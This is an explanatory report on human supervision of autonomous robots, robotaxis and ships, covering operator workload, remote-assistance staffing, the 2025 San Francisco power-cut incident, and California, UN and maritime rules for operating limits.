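| | NT | IT | Robots, no waiting | Robots, 15-second wait |
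|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy surroundings | 60 s | 15 s | 5 | 3 |
| Hard surroundings | 20 s | 15 s | 2 | 1 |
| Hard surroundings, skilled operator | 20 s | 10 s | 3 | 1 |

Working faster doesn't help the skilled operator here unless the waits also get shorter.

To measure real waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones that flew themselves. The participants adjusted the drones' routes and schedules when plans changed, seven times in one half-hour session and 13 times in the other. Each person used one of four displays: a text table, a graphical timeline, a timeline that also warned of busy periods and suggested changes, or one on which the computer armed and fired weapons unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds.

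Problems that the participants had not noticed caused 63 percent of the waiting in the quieter session and 72 percent in the busier one. Including the waits lowered the estimated number of drones per person by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the display. The reduction was 36 percent even when the computer handled the weapons. People who received warnings of busy periods struggled in the busier session because they became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each display, so some of these differences may be due to differences between the participants.

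### Performance in harder surroundings

Crandall and Goodrich, in *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface* (2003), measured the combined effect of neglect and difficult surroundings on a robot's performance. Forty students with no experience of driving the robots guided simulated ones through mazes. Whenever a participant left a robot, a computer decided how long they had to stay away, and during that time they steered a second robot or did two-digit sums. Crandall and Goodrich scored each maze's complexity from 0 to 1 by its junctions and clutter, and measured performance as the robot's progress towards its goal, relative to the fastest possible.

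Participants used two of three control modes: steering with a joystick, telling the robot what to do at the next junction, or marking a series of waypoints on a map. In every mode, performance fell as the maze became more complex and as neglect lasted longer. At a complexity of 0.35, a robot following waypoints was still performing at about 40 percent of capacity after 30 seconds alone, while robots in the other modes had stopped or nearly stopped making progress. Added complexity reduced performance most in the junction mode.

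Crandall and colleagues then tested whether such measurements could predict how well one person would run a team. They measured neglect and interaction times with 13 people, predicted how long someone with three robots would take to reach nine goals, and had 24 other people try it. The predictions were close in simple worlds, but in complex worlds, teams that relied mostly on junction-by-junction commands finished much sooner than predicted. Their operators had spread the robots out, waited for a goal to appear near one of them and ignored the rest. An operator can cope well with overload by leaving a robot idle when any robot can do the job, but not when each one carries a passenger.

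Olsen and Wood measured fan-out directly. Groups of eight people raced to find ten targets in mazes that stayed hidden until a robot explored them. Each person had 18 simulated robots, more than anyone was likely to manage, and the researchers counted how many were active on average.

| Type of robot | Active robots, 35% of maze blocked | Active robots, 22% blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
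| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a way round nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 |

The planning robots gained most from clearer mazes, improving by nearly 80 percent. A staffing limit set in easy surroundings could therefore be badly wrong in hard ones, especially for capable robots.

Speed also affected the number of active robots, which fell from 4.4 to 1.6 when Olsen and Wood made the bouncing robots five times as fast, because faster robots reach the next obstacle sooner. When the surroundings get harder, an operator could therefore slow the fleet instead of adding staff, though each robot would get less done.

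These simulated robots never crashed. Real crashes would make people trust the robots less and step in sooner. Even in simulation, Olsen and Wood found that people left robots alone for less time than the robots could run unaided, because people often redirected a robot before it got stuck.

### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

The largest field trials were part of OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. At Fort Campbell's urban training site in November 2021, small drones and wheeled robots searched buildings for printed tags that represented intelligence, bombs and hostile fighters. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) concluded in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can supervise such a swarm.

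The swarm commander wore a virtual-reality headset and could not see the site directly. On the main days of data collection, the swarm had roughly 80 to 90 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones, which the commander controlled in the same way as the real ones.

The commander gave orders such as "survey this building", because no one could run that many robots by attending to each in turn. Software chose suitable vehicles for each order, and the vehicles planned their own routes. On the day officials visited to watch, the opening plan contained eight orders for 91 real vehicles. The fan-out formula does not apply directly, because one interaction can serve dozens of robots.

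Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. They counted a score of 60 or more out of 100 as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 percent) reached that level, or about half an hour in 17 hours. Overload occurred in eight of the 12 shifts, and the longest unbroken period lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds. The commanders still completed their missions.

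Under pressure to keep vehicles moving while the officials were watching, the commander intervened early to free vehicles that had blocked one another at launch, instead of letting them clear the blockage themselves. During that time, 16 percent of the estimates were in overload, compared with 5 percent for the rest of that shift.

The next day, the commander at one point reached overload while fixing a display fault with only two drones active. The gusts were the strongest the team had faced on a shift, and its radio network kept failing. Average workload over that shift was almost the same as on the visitors' day. A limit on the number of vehicles alone would not guard against this kind of overload.

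The trials show that one person can supervise many robots, but not that any trained person could. Both commanders had helped develop the system, and other people changed batteries, acted as safety spotters and relayed messages. The workload scores are rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload with a model, and stress seems to have inflated the estimates of physical effort. They also don't measure p, the chance that a supervisor resolves a problem in time.

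Other teams in DARPA programmes have put a whole fleet under one person. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET system, designed to let one operator supervise more than 150 vehicles. In DARPA's underground exploration contest, a team that had planned for very little human involvement found that its supervisor had to catch the robots' mistakes in reporting objects. According to *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021), the supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew, then fell sharply after seemingly small improvements to the system.

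Commercial delivery drones may be easier to supervise. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), pilots supervised 10 or 24 of them, and their estimated workload never came near the overload threshold. In one 24-drone condition, average workload during routine flying fell by almost ten points over the session. With so little to do, these pilots may face the vigilance problem that Bainbridge described among control-room operators.

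### How much skill helps

A skilled operator can shorten both the visits and the waits, but few experiments have measured by how much. The review *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018) lists working memory, dividing attention, multitasking, spatial ability and experience of the task as the abilities that matter. In *Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (2012), Chen and Barnes found that people with better spatial ability did better at tasks that required visual scanning. Video-gaming experience was also related to how well people handled several tasks at once. This does not prove that gaming improves supervision, because people who are good at dividing their attention may enjoy games more.

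Comparing the two OFFSET commanders doesn't settle the matter either. Both played video games for three to eight hours a week and spent about as long using the swarm's interface. The one who had commanded at every field exercise was in overload in 1.7 percent of the estimates, and the other, who had attended only two, in 4.8 percent. But the less experienced commander also commanded on the visitors' day and during the windy shift.

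Differences in motivation can look like differences in skill. Some of the paid participants in Olsen and Wood's early tests made little effort, and fan-out was much higher and more uniform with cash prizes. Crandall and colleagues advise measuring neglect and interaction times with people who have the same skills as the eventual operators. A company that bases its staffing on tests with keen volunteers may give its night shift more robots than it can supervise.

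Skill is easier to test here than in an airliner or a level 3 car, because robots with short neglect times need help often. In the example, an operator with three robots that each need a visit every 75 seconds would make 300 visits in about two hours. If the operator responded correctly every time, that would be roughly enough to show that p is at least 0.99. An employer could run such a test in realistic surroundings and set each operator's limit from the result, but the test would show little about how the operator handles rare emergencies, which may need different skills.

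### Automation that adapts to workload

A fixed number of robots per person will be too low in quiet periods and too high in busy ones. To address this, adaptive automation takes over some of the operator's tasks as workload rises and returns them when it falls.

In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (2009), Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser had participants identify targets in images from simulated drones, plan routes for ground robots, answer radio messages and watch for changes on a map. Participants worked without help, with software that always identified the targets, or with adaptive software that did so only when they began to miss changes on the map. Both kinds of software improved participants' awareness of the situation and reduced their workload. The adaptive software reduced workload further and helped participants notice more changes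 than the constant software did.

Adams and colleagues describe a later experiment in which Heard and others (2020) used live workload estimates to adjust the level of automation in a simulated drone-control task. Overall performance also improved.

The main objection is that operators lose track of which tasks the software is doing. If it starts identifying targets without the operator noticing, both may do the job, and if it stops unnoticed, neither will. Sarter and Woods described similar confusion among airline pilots in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995). The 2009 experiment limited this risk by switching only one task between the operator and the software. A designer could also have the software request confirmation before it takes over, but the request would arrive when the operator is busiest.

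Timing is another difficulty because the body responds slowly to a change in workload. *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* (2025) used data from five-minute conditions to allow for this. The longest spell of overload at Fort Campbell lasted less than four minutes, so help triggered only by a clear signal may come too late. *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025) presents work on forecasting workload from wearable sensors that track the heart, eyes, muscles, movement and voice. A forecast would give the software time to act, but false alarms would cause unnecessary changes of role.

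Taking a few robots away from a busy operator may not quickly make the work feel lighter. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), 34 people across two studies monitored simulated drone swarms that changed in size between episodes. Small changes barely affected performance, but after a small reduction, participants still felt about as loaded as before. Large changes in either direction seemed to reset their sense of workload. An overloaded supervisor might therefore benefit more from handing over a large part of the fleet at once than from losing one drone at a time. The studies used only a monitoring task, so this needs testing with supervisors who also have to intervene.

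### What a robot does while it waits

Interface design affects how long machines wait. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compares three ways for a remote operator to guide automated vehicles that have stopped at roadworks. Average waits grew with the number of requests under all three methods. Waits were shortest when operators planned a path for the vehicle and longest when they guided its trajectory. A company could therefore assign more vehicles to each operator by changing the software, without hiring more skilled people.

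*Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates how busy one person would be supervising ten robots that are learning to handle objects. The researchers timed a single robot on four tasks. On the most demanding, which involved a test tube, the robot ran for 1,365 seconds and needed 42 seconds of help. At that rate, ten robots would keep the operator busy 31 percent of the time. On the least demanding task, ten robots would keep the operator busy only 8.5 percent of the time. Both figures are far below the 70 percent at which performance tends to suffer.

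The researchers point out that these averages don't limit how many robots may call for help at once or how long each may wait. They propose staggering the robots' schedules and pausing any robot that is waiting. For a laboratory robot, a pause is usually a good minimal risk condition, and a long queue does little more than delay the work. A driverless taxi that stops in a live traffic lane needs a response much sooner, so the company running it may need more staff even if the average workload is the same.

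## Robotaxis and their remote staff

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself with nobody at the wheel. Unlike a level 3 car, it has no driver to take over when the software reaches a situation it cannot handle, so it has to stop safely by itself or get help from someone in an office. Private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Waymo, the largest American operator, belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

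### Advice and control

SAE International distinguishes remote assistance, in which the vehicle's software keeps driving, from remote driving, in which a person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. Data typically takes 250 milliseconds to travel between a Waymo car and the company's staff abroad, and in that time a car at 50 km/h covers about 3.5 metres. This delay would be a serious handicap for someone steering but hardly matters when staff are answering a question about a stationary car.

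Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, and Waymo both described their remote staff as advisers in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. When a Waymo car meets an ambiguous situation, its software sends a request to an available agent certified for that type of question. Some requests are as simple as checking whether the cabin is clean, while others involve suggesting a path around an obstacle. The agent usually responds within seconds and can then take another request. The software remains in charge of the car throughout, and it resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.

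Some companies also allow limited remote driving as a backup. Tesla's staff can take control of a robotaxi only when it is stationary, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo's staff have a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 they had used it only in training.

The remote agent's judgement still matters, although the companies all argue that bad advice is not dangerous because the software can reject it. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites a case that casts doubt on their argument. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Software can check whether a suggested path is clear, but it has a much weaker check on the answer to a question it could not settle itself.

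### How Waymo widened its service

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020 in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, where the streets are wide and the weather is mostly dry. San Francisco took longer. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, admitted Waymo to its four programmes for self-driving cars one at a time: unpaid rides with a safety driver in July 2019, paid rides with a safety driver in February 2022, unpaid rides without one in November 2022, and paid rides without one in August 2023.

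A second agency, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), decides where and in what conditions the cars may drive. The August 2023 approval let Waymo carry paying passengers throughout its DMV-approved operational design domain (ODD), which covered San Francisco and parts of San Mateo County when Waymo applied, according to CPUC (2025).

Waymo later expanded to freeways. It began carrying employees on them without a safety driver in Phoenix in January 2024, and members of the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. Its 2022 California permit already covered rain and light fog. Snow has taken longer, and Waymo has tested for several winters in places such as Michigan. By February 2026 it had about 3,000 cars in six cities and was providing more than 400,000 paid trips a week.

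Much of the evidence for each step comes from Waymo itself. Waymo (2024) told the CPUC that it decides when it is ready using a method it published in October 2020, which covers the system's design, testing and daily operation. It also compares its crash record with that of human drivers in the same areas. Over their first 127 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were involved in 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than those drivers. This is strong evidence about the roads where the cars drove most of those miles, but weaker for road types or emergencies they have rarely encountered.

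In January 2026 the CPUC asked whether a company should have to attest again to 30 days of experience on the road when it makes a major change to its ODD, such as adding freeways. Waymo (2026) opposed the idea, arguing that the requirement exists to give new fleets some experience in California before they carry passengers, and that established companies already have that experience. This argument is persuasive when a company adds a few streets like those it already serves, but less so when it adds its first freeway, where a car that stops in its lane is in much more danger.

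### Who answers the requests

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars in its fleet. Keeping 70 posts filled around the clock takes roughly 300 people working 40 hours a week. About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two cities in the Philippines. A senior team based entirely in the United States deals with collisions, police officers and towing.

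Waymo's letter to Markey describes the requirements for agents in some detail:

- a valid driving licence and at least five years with a clean driving record
- drug tests, a criminal background check, and tests of colour vision and spatial recognition
- for staff in the Philippines, upper-intermediate English and training in local US road rules
- practice on recordings of real events, supervised work with the live tools, and a certification test for each type of request
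- recertification every six months

Waymo scores agents on the accuracy and speed of their answers, and immediately decertifies any who make a mistake until they complete further training. These scores measure skill much better than an airline captain's hours or a driver's years on the road, because they test the task itself, which agents do many times a shift. However, the scores give little indication of how agents would cope with an unusual emergency.

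Licensing has caused more argument, because Waymo's agents in the Philippines need a Philippine licence but not an American one. Markey's office calls this an unprecedented safety risk because road rules differ between countries, and found that no other company it questioned had a similar policy. Waymo's task certification is probably a better test than either country's driving exam, since the agents do not drive. But unlike the requirements for a licence, the certification tests and pass rates are not public.

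All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their vehicles request help. Without Waymo's figure, nobody outside the company can tell whether 70 agents is more than it needs or barely enough.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but in some cases the software prompted a remote agent to confirm that the car could proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes these checks as a precaution from the early days of its service. They had worked well in smaller power cuts.

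Waymo gave the CPUC this account of the day:

| Time | Events |
|---|---|
| 12 pm | The first signals go dark, and the cars cope without notable problems |
| 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own sites have lost power |
| 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, answers slow down, and some cars wait at dark junctions |
| 5.55 pm | Waymo suspends the service and speeds up the recall |
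| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they also made 1,593 stops that, by the CPUC's definition, lasted two minutes or more and left the car unable to proceed without outside help. City officials and reporters have described this as 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently mistaking stops for cars. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96 percent of all the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest.

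A stop of a few minutes can do a lot of harm in the wrong place. The city's transport planning agency reported that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation (SFCTA, 2026). Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported from a city hearing that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold because the surge had also overwhelmed the hotline.

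Waymo has since added a way to mark a whole district as blacked out, so its cars have more context at dark signals and send fewer confirmation requests. An automatic alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. The company also told the hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents and trained its hotline staff further, but it could not say how many people it had added.

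Cutting the number of requests is the best of these changes because it removes the bottleneck, but it only helps in power cuts. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, says in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could block roads and knock out both the traffic lights and the mobile network at the same time.

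A level 4 vehicle is meant to be its own fallback. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith writes that level 3 is arguably the more accurate label if the vehicle waits for an answer by pausing in a live lane where a human driver would not. For four years Smith has urged SAE International to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

### Why staffing for the average fails

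Suppose a company has 3,000 cars on the road, each car requests help once every two hours, and each request takes an agent one minute. These figures are invented because the companies keep the real ones secret. The fleet would make 1,500 requests an hour, which is 1,500 minutes of work, enough to keep 25 agents busy.

If the cars run into trouble independently, the number of requests in progress stays close to 25. With 40 agents on duty, all of them would be busy while a car waited only about 0.2% of the time. Larger fleets have an advantage because random peaks are smaller relative to the average.

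A power cut makes the cars need help for the same reason at the same time, so the peaks no longer average out:

| Situation | Requests per hour | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,500 | 25 |
| Tenfold surge for 800 cars in one city | 5,100 | 85 |
| Tenfold surge for all 3,000 cars | 15,000 | 250 |

In the worst case, the 40 agents can answer 40 cars a minute, so each of the 3,000 cars gets an answer every 75 minutes. A car drives for about 12 minutes and then waits for about an hour. Even if only 800 cars in one city are affected, the average wait is about 20 minutes. Cars in every other city wait just as long, unless the company gives them priority or a separate group of agents.

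The example assumes that every car stops and waits until an agent answers, which is too pessimistic for a fleet like Waymo's. But it is too optimistic in other ways, because each request may take longer in an emergency, and stalled cars can block other robotaxis, which then need help too. Smith observed this blocking in San Francisco and suggested that some cars may have to move before others can. The robots-per-person formula doesn't account for any of this because it uses average times.

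When harm is modeled as h(1 − p), a shared disturbance raises h for hundreds of cars at once. It also lowers p, because even an excellent agent cannot help a car at the back of the queue.

Keeping 225 extra agents on standby for a rare event would be expensive. A company can instead reduce the number of cars to match the available staff. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer cars available if necessary. This limit responds to both the surroundings and the supervisors, and it can change within minutes, but it has to take effect early. When Waymo suspended its service, nearly an hour after the surge began, its cars had to get through dark junctions to reach the depot.

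### Limiting remote operation to places where the car can stop itself

Companies often present remote staff as a way to get a vehicle through places its software cannot handle. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, argue that this can be dangerous. In their example, an automated car reaches roadworks outside its ODD and calls a remote operator, who starts to guide it through. Halfway along, the connection fails, and the software has to bring the car to a safe stop in surroundings it was not designed for.

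If the roadworks were inside the ODD, the software could stop the car safely, but then the software should not have needed the operator. Remote operation therefore either is unnecessary or lacks a reliable backup. A better connection reduces the problem but does not remove it, because it still depends on phone masts and network traffic that the company does not control.

Braking in a straight line is not a good enough fallback either. Some of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car losing its connection on a city street. They found a high probability that a car behind would hit the disconnected car, even when it braked no harder than a human driver would.

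Brettin and colleagues therefore propose a separate ODD for remote operation. A person may assist or drive the vehicle only where it can reach an adequate minimal risk condition without a connection. A dedicated system could do this. Its task would be easier than the main software's because it would only have to stop the vehicle safely, not complete the trip.

They illustrate the idea with a vehicle on a German highway with an 80 km/h speed limit:

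| Weather | Can the software drive? | Can the vehicle stop safely if the remote connection fails? | Who may drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Yes | Yes | The software |
| Rain | No | Yes | A remote operator |
| Snow | No | No | Nobody |

An authority could permit this vehicle in summer and refuse it in winter. If it started to snow in summer, the vehicle would stop immediately.

The idea makes such a vehicle easier to assess for approval. The company has to prove that the vehicle can stop safely, which engineers can test on a track, rather than that the connection will hold or that an operator will react in time.

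But the proposal gives up much of the commercial appeal of remote operation, since the vehicle isn't allowed to go everywhere an operator could drive it. Brettin and colleagues concede that the stopping system would amount to level 4 automation, because it couldn't rely on a person as a fallback. Companies turn to remote operators partly to avoid building such automation for difficult places. The paper is purely conceptual and doesn't design or test a stopping system. It also leaves open how the vehicle would detect every boundary of its new domain. One of the researchers works for Vay, a company that develops remotely driven cars.

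The researchers acknowledge that a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk can cause harm. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet.

A safe stop protects against a lost connection, but not against wrong advice from an operator who is still connected, as in the school bus case. It also does not protect against late answers, which were the main problem in San Francisco. Waymo told the CPUC that its cars "wait until their requests are addressed". The fallback should therefore also start when a car has waited too long for an answer. Aurora's lorries already pull off the freeway if nobody responds to a request, whatever the reason.

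### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, with identical requirements under two treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada were among the 13 countries that voted for the rules under the 1998 agreement, which does not provide for this mutual recognition. The forum's officials expect the rules to take effect in January 2027.

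The new rules contain fewer fixed numbers than UN Regulation 157. According to a UN meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, they rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety case, its safety management and monitoring of vehicles in use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The manufacturer must use simulation, track tests and real-road driving to show that its system can safely perform the entire driving task, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that the rules also require audits of the manufacturer's safety management and proof that its test methods, including simulations, are credible.

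This approach lets manufacturers set their own ODD limits if they can justify them. It suits a technology that changes quickly, but it depends heavily on how well national authorities can judge a long technical argument. The UN's publicised requirements cover the manufacturer's processes and the vehicle, but do not include a licence or training standard for remote staff. A good safety case should still cover remote staff if the vehicle relies on their answers, including what happens when hundreds of vehicles need answers at once.

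### California's rules for limits and staff

California's rules are much more specific. Under regulations that took effect on 28 April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to offer a commercial service. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the minimum as 50,000 miles of testing in each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The company must also submit a safety case.

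The DMV can now limit a fleet's size, location and speed, and the weather in which it may operate. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit. When Cruise's cars were blocking emergency vehicles in August 2023, the agency had to persuade the company to halve its fleet. The new powers let it respond to a specific weakness, for example by keeping a fleet off the roads in fog until the company has fixed the problem.

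The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) summarises the state's new requirements for remote staff. Remote assistants need a driving licence, training and certification for their tasks. Remote drivers must also have held a licence for three years and have no penalty points for negligent driving. The DMV accepts foreign licences, so Waymo can continue to use staff in the Philippines. Remote drivers of heavy lorries may drive for no more than 11 hours within a 14-hour period, but this limit doesn't apply to remote drivers of lighter vehicles.

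Several of the rules address problems that arose in the power cut. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Local officials can close an area to driverless vehicles, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes of receiving the message. These duties will be hard to meet if the cars are queuing for remote assistance. The Assembly's summary lists no minimum number of staff per vehicle and no deadline for answering a vehicle's request for help.

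Companies must also report each "immobilization", defined as a stop in a live lane that ends only when someone retrieves the vehicle or drives it away, in person or remotely. A car that waits 20 minutes for advice and then drives on by itself does not count. Under that definition, more than 96 percent of the 1,593 long stops during the power cut would go unreported to the DMV. The CPUC collects figures on stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo treats its regular reports of them as confidential.

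### Federal plans

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance. NHTSA collects crash reports, can order recalls, and can attach conditions when it exempts a vehicle from normal design rules. Zoox's robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals, has an exemption that permits remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements.

Senator Edward J. Markey has announced a bill that would set standards for remote staff's location, qualifications and connection delay, and would require companies to report more data, according to his office. Figures on how often cars request help would be the most useful part of the bill, because regulators need them to judge whether a company has enough staff. Limits on location and delay would matter less for advice than for remote driving. Waymo told the San Francisco hearing that the location of its agents had no effect on its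 response to the power cut. Waits of several minutes are more likely to come from long queues than from an extra tenth of a second in transmission.

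## Ships that call a control centre in time

Designers of autonomous ships want the ship to call a person before its software reaches its limits, early enough for that person to understand the situation and act. They want the early call because a ship cannot stop and wait for an answer as easily as a robotaxi usually can. A loaded cargo ship may need more than a kilometre to stop, and wind and current can then push it towards rocks or other traffic.

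In *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, argue that the car industry's operational design domain (ODD) is too narrow for ships because it leaves out what people are responsible for. They expect most autonomous ships to share control with an operator, either on board or in a remote control centre. Their method of setting operating limits, the "operational envelope", is built around the ship's call to a control centre. It covers the conditions in which a ship may sail and who controls what in each.

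### What the envelope contains

One part of the envelope describes the states the ship may be in. These include external conditions, such as traffic density and wind, and internal ones, such as the ship's stability and the condition of its sensors and engine. The other part assigns each of the ship's functions to the automation, the operator or both. In one example, the automation runs energy production, people handle the cargo, and the two share navigation.

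For each function, every state in the envelope must have exactly one assignment. A gap would leave nobody in charge, and an overlap could lead the operator to assume the software was in control while the software left control to the operator.

Rødseth and colleagues illustrate the method with a voyage between the Norwegian ports of Orkanger and Trondheim. They group the round trip's 20 legs and port operations into six types of situation, such as a transit through sheltered water. During that transit, the automation navigates in normal traffic. If traffic becomes too dense, it calls the operator to take over and keeps steering until the operator does.

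The method should also make it easier to move a ship to a new route. Five of the six sets of approval guidelines that the researchers reviewed required the applicant to specify a geographical area, so a new route could require repeating much of the approval. With an envelope, the owner would only have to show that each situation on the new route falls within one already approved.

This works only if the envelope includes everything that matters. Two channels can have the same depth, wind and traffic density, but one may have stronger currents or more leisure boats. The researchers acknowledge that they are still working out how to ensure an envelope is complete.

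### Failures and fallback states

In *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, Fjørtoft and Rødseth include anticipated failures in the envelope. If designers have planned for the loss of one radar, for instance, the ship can keep sailing within its envelope, perhaps with the operator doing more of the work.

A planned handover to the operator is also part of normal operation. The ship leaves its envelope only if something fails in a way nobody anticipated, conditions exceed the limits, or the operator does not respond in time. It then enters a fallback state that its designers defined in advance, such as stopping and holding position.

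A fallback state is much the same as a minimal risk condition, but Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* (maritime autonomous surface ships), prefer the term "fallback" because the risk only has to be tolerable, not minimal. The distinction matters at sea because a ship with a stopped engine may still be in danger.

### The timing condition

The central rule compares two times:

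response deadline > maximum response time

The maximum response time is the longest the operator may need to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. The response deadline is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe before it must enter a fallback state. If the response deadline is longer than the maximum response time, the operator can leave the controls and do something else. Rødseth and Wennersberg call this constrained autonomy.

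Rødseth and Wennersberg use an ordinary autopilot as an example. On an empty sea, an officer who knows that no collision is possible for some time can leave the autopilot to steer unwatched. Near obstacles, the officer has to keep watch. If engineers add a radar that reliably warns of danger early enough, the officer can stop watching again, although the autopilot steers as before. They conclude that autonomy is either present or absent in a given situation and does not come in levels.

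The automation therefore has to call for help before it reaches the edge of its ODD. A system that can handle winds of up to 40 knots, for example, might have to call at 30 if the wind is rising quickly. When the software can still control the ship but cannot predict for how long, the operator has to stay close and remain responsible.

Fjørtoft and Rødseth calculate the deadline by adding up how long the steps take in each sequence of events that could force the ship into a fallback state. The shortest total is the deadline. If a developing traffic conflict would force a stop in 12 minutes but an engine fault would do so in four, the operator has four minutes. Using the shortest total follows the same principle as setting the limit by the weakest score instead of the average.

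### Open water and a busy strait

These invented figures show how the rule works. In open water, a ship and an oncoming vessel each travel at 15 knots. The ship's radar detects the other vessel 12 nautical miles away, and the automation must begin a fallback manoeuvre if the conflict is still unresolved at 3 nautical miles. The gap closes at 30 knots, so the operator has 18 minutes to resolve the conflict.

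In a busy strait, a ship and a ferry are each travelling at 10 knots. The ferry can appear from behind a headland only 1.5 miles away, and the ship must begin its fallback manoeuvre at one mile, which leaves 90 seconds. If the ship's sensors do not detect small boats until they are 1.1 miles away, a boat approaching at the same speed leaves only 18 seconds.

Suppose a practised operator in the control centre needs at most 60 seconds to take over and an unpractised one needs 150. An officer asleep on board, with nobody on duty ashore, needs 20 minutes. The table shows when the bridge may be unattended:

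| Situation | Deadline | Practised operator (60 s) | Unpractised operator (150 s) | Sleeping officer (20 min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | 18 min | Yes | Yes | No |
| Busy strait | 90 s | Yes | No | No |
| Strait with small boats | 18 s | No | No | No |

In open water, either operator has plenty of time, so practice doesn't change the limit. In the strait with small boats, even the practised operator would be too late, so they must already be at the controls. Extra skill widens the limits only where the deadline is between 60 and 150 seconds.

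Slowing down can also widen the operating limits. If the ship slows from 15 knots to 10 in open water, the gap closes at 25 knots and the deadline rises to almost 22 minutes, just enough for the sleeping officer. Rødseth and Wennersberg think letting a crew sleep through the night may be feasible on the open sea in fair weather, with a good long-range radar.

The timing condition is necessary for safety but does not guarantee it, because an operator who takes over in time can still make the wrong decision. In the model of harm as h(1 − p), late and wrong responses both lower p, and the condition addresses only late ones.

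### Why the researchers would keep an operator

Rødseth and colleagues give several reasons why ships suit shared control better than cars do. A large ship costs far more than a car and can do far more damage, so paying people to supervise it makes economic sense. Most merchant ships are slow and have room to manoeuvre, which gives an operator time to understand the situation. Software can model wind, visibility and fixed obstacles, but it generally cannot predict what a person steering another ship will do in a complex situation.

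Rødseth and Wennersberg doubt that full autonomy is viable or even desirable for ships. Owners are unlikely to leave such valuable property unsupervised, and the law will still require a captain with some control. Components will eventually fail, and people will probably have to repair or salvage the ship. They argue that if a company needs a control centre anyway, leaving some of the hardest situations to its staff is usually cheaper than automating them all.

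The economic argument is the strongest, but it depends on how many ships each operator supervises. Assigning one operator to each ship would save little labour compared with a crewed bridge, and an operator supervising 20 ships might not be free when one of them calls.

They also argue, less convincingly, that full autonomy is inconsistent with giving a ship new instructions during its voyage. A robotaxi can still do all the driving after its passenger changes the destination.

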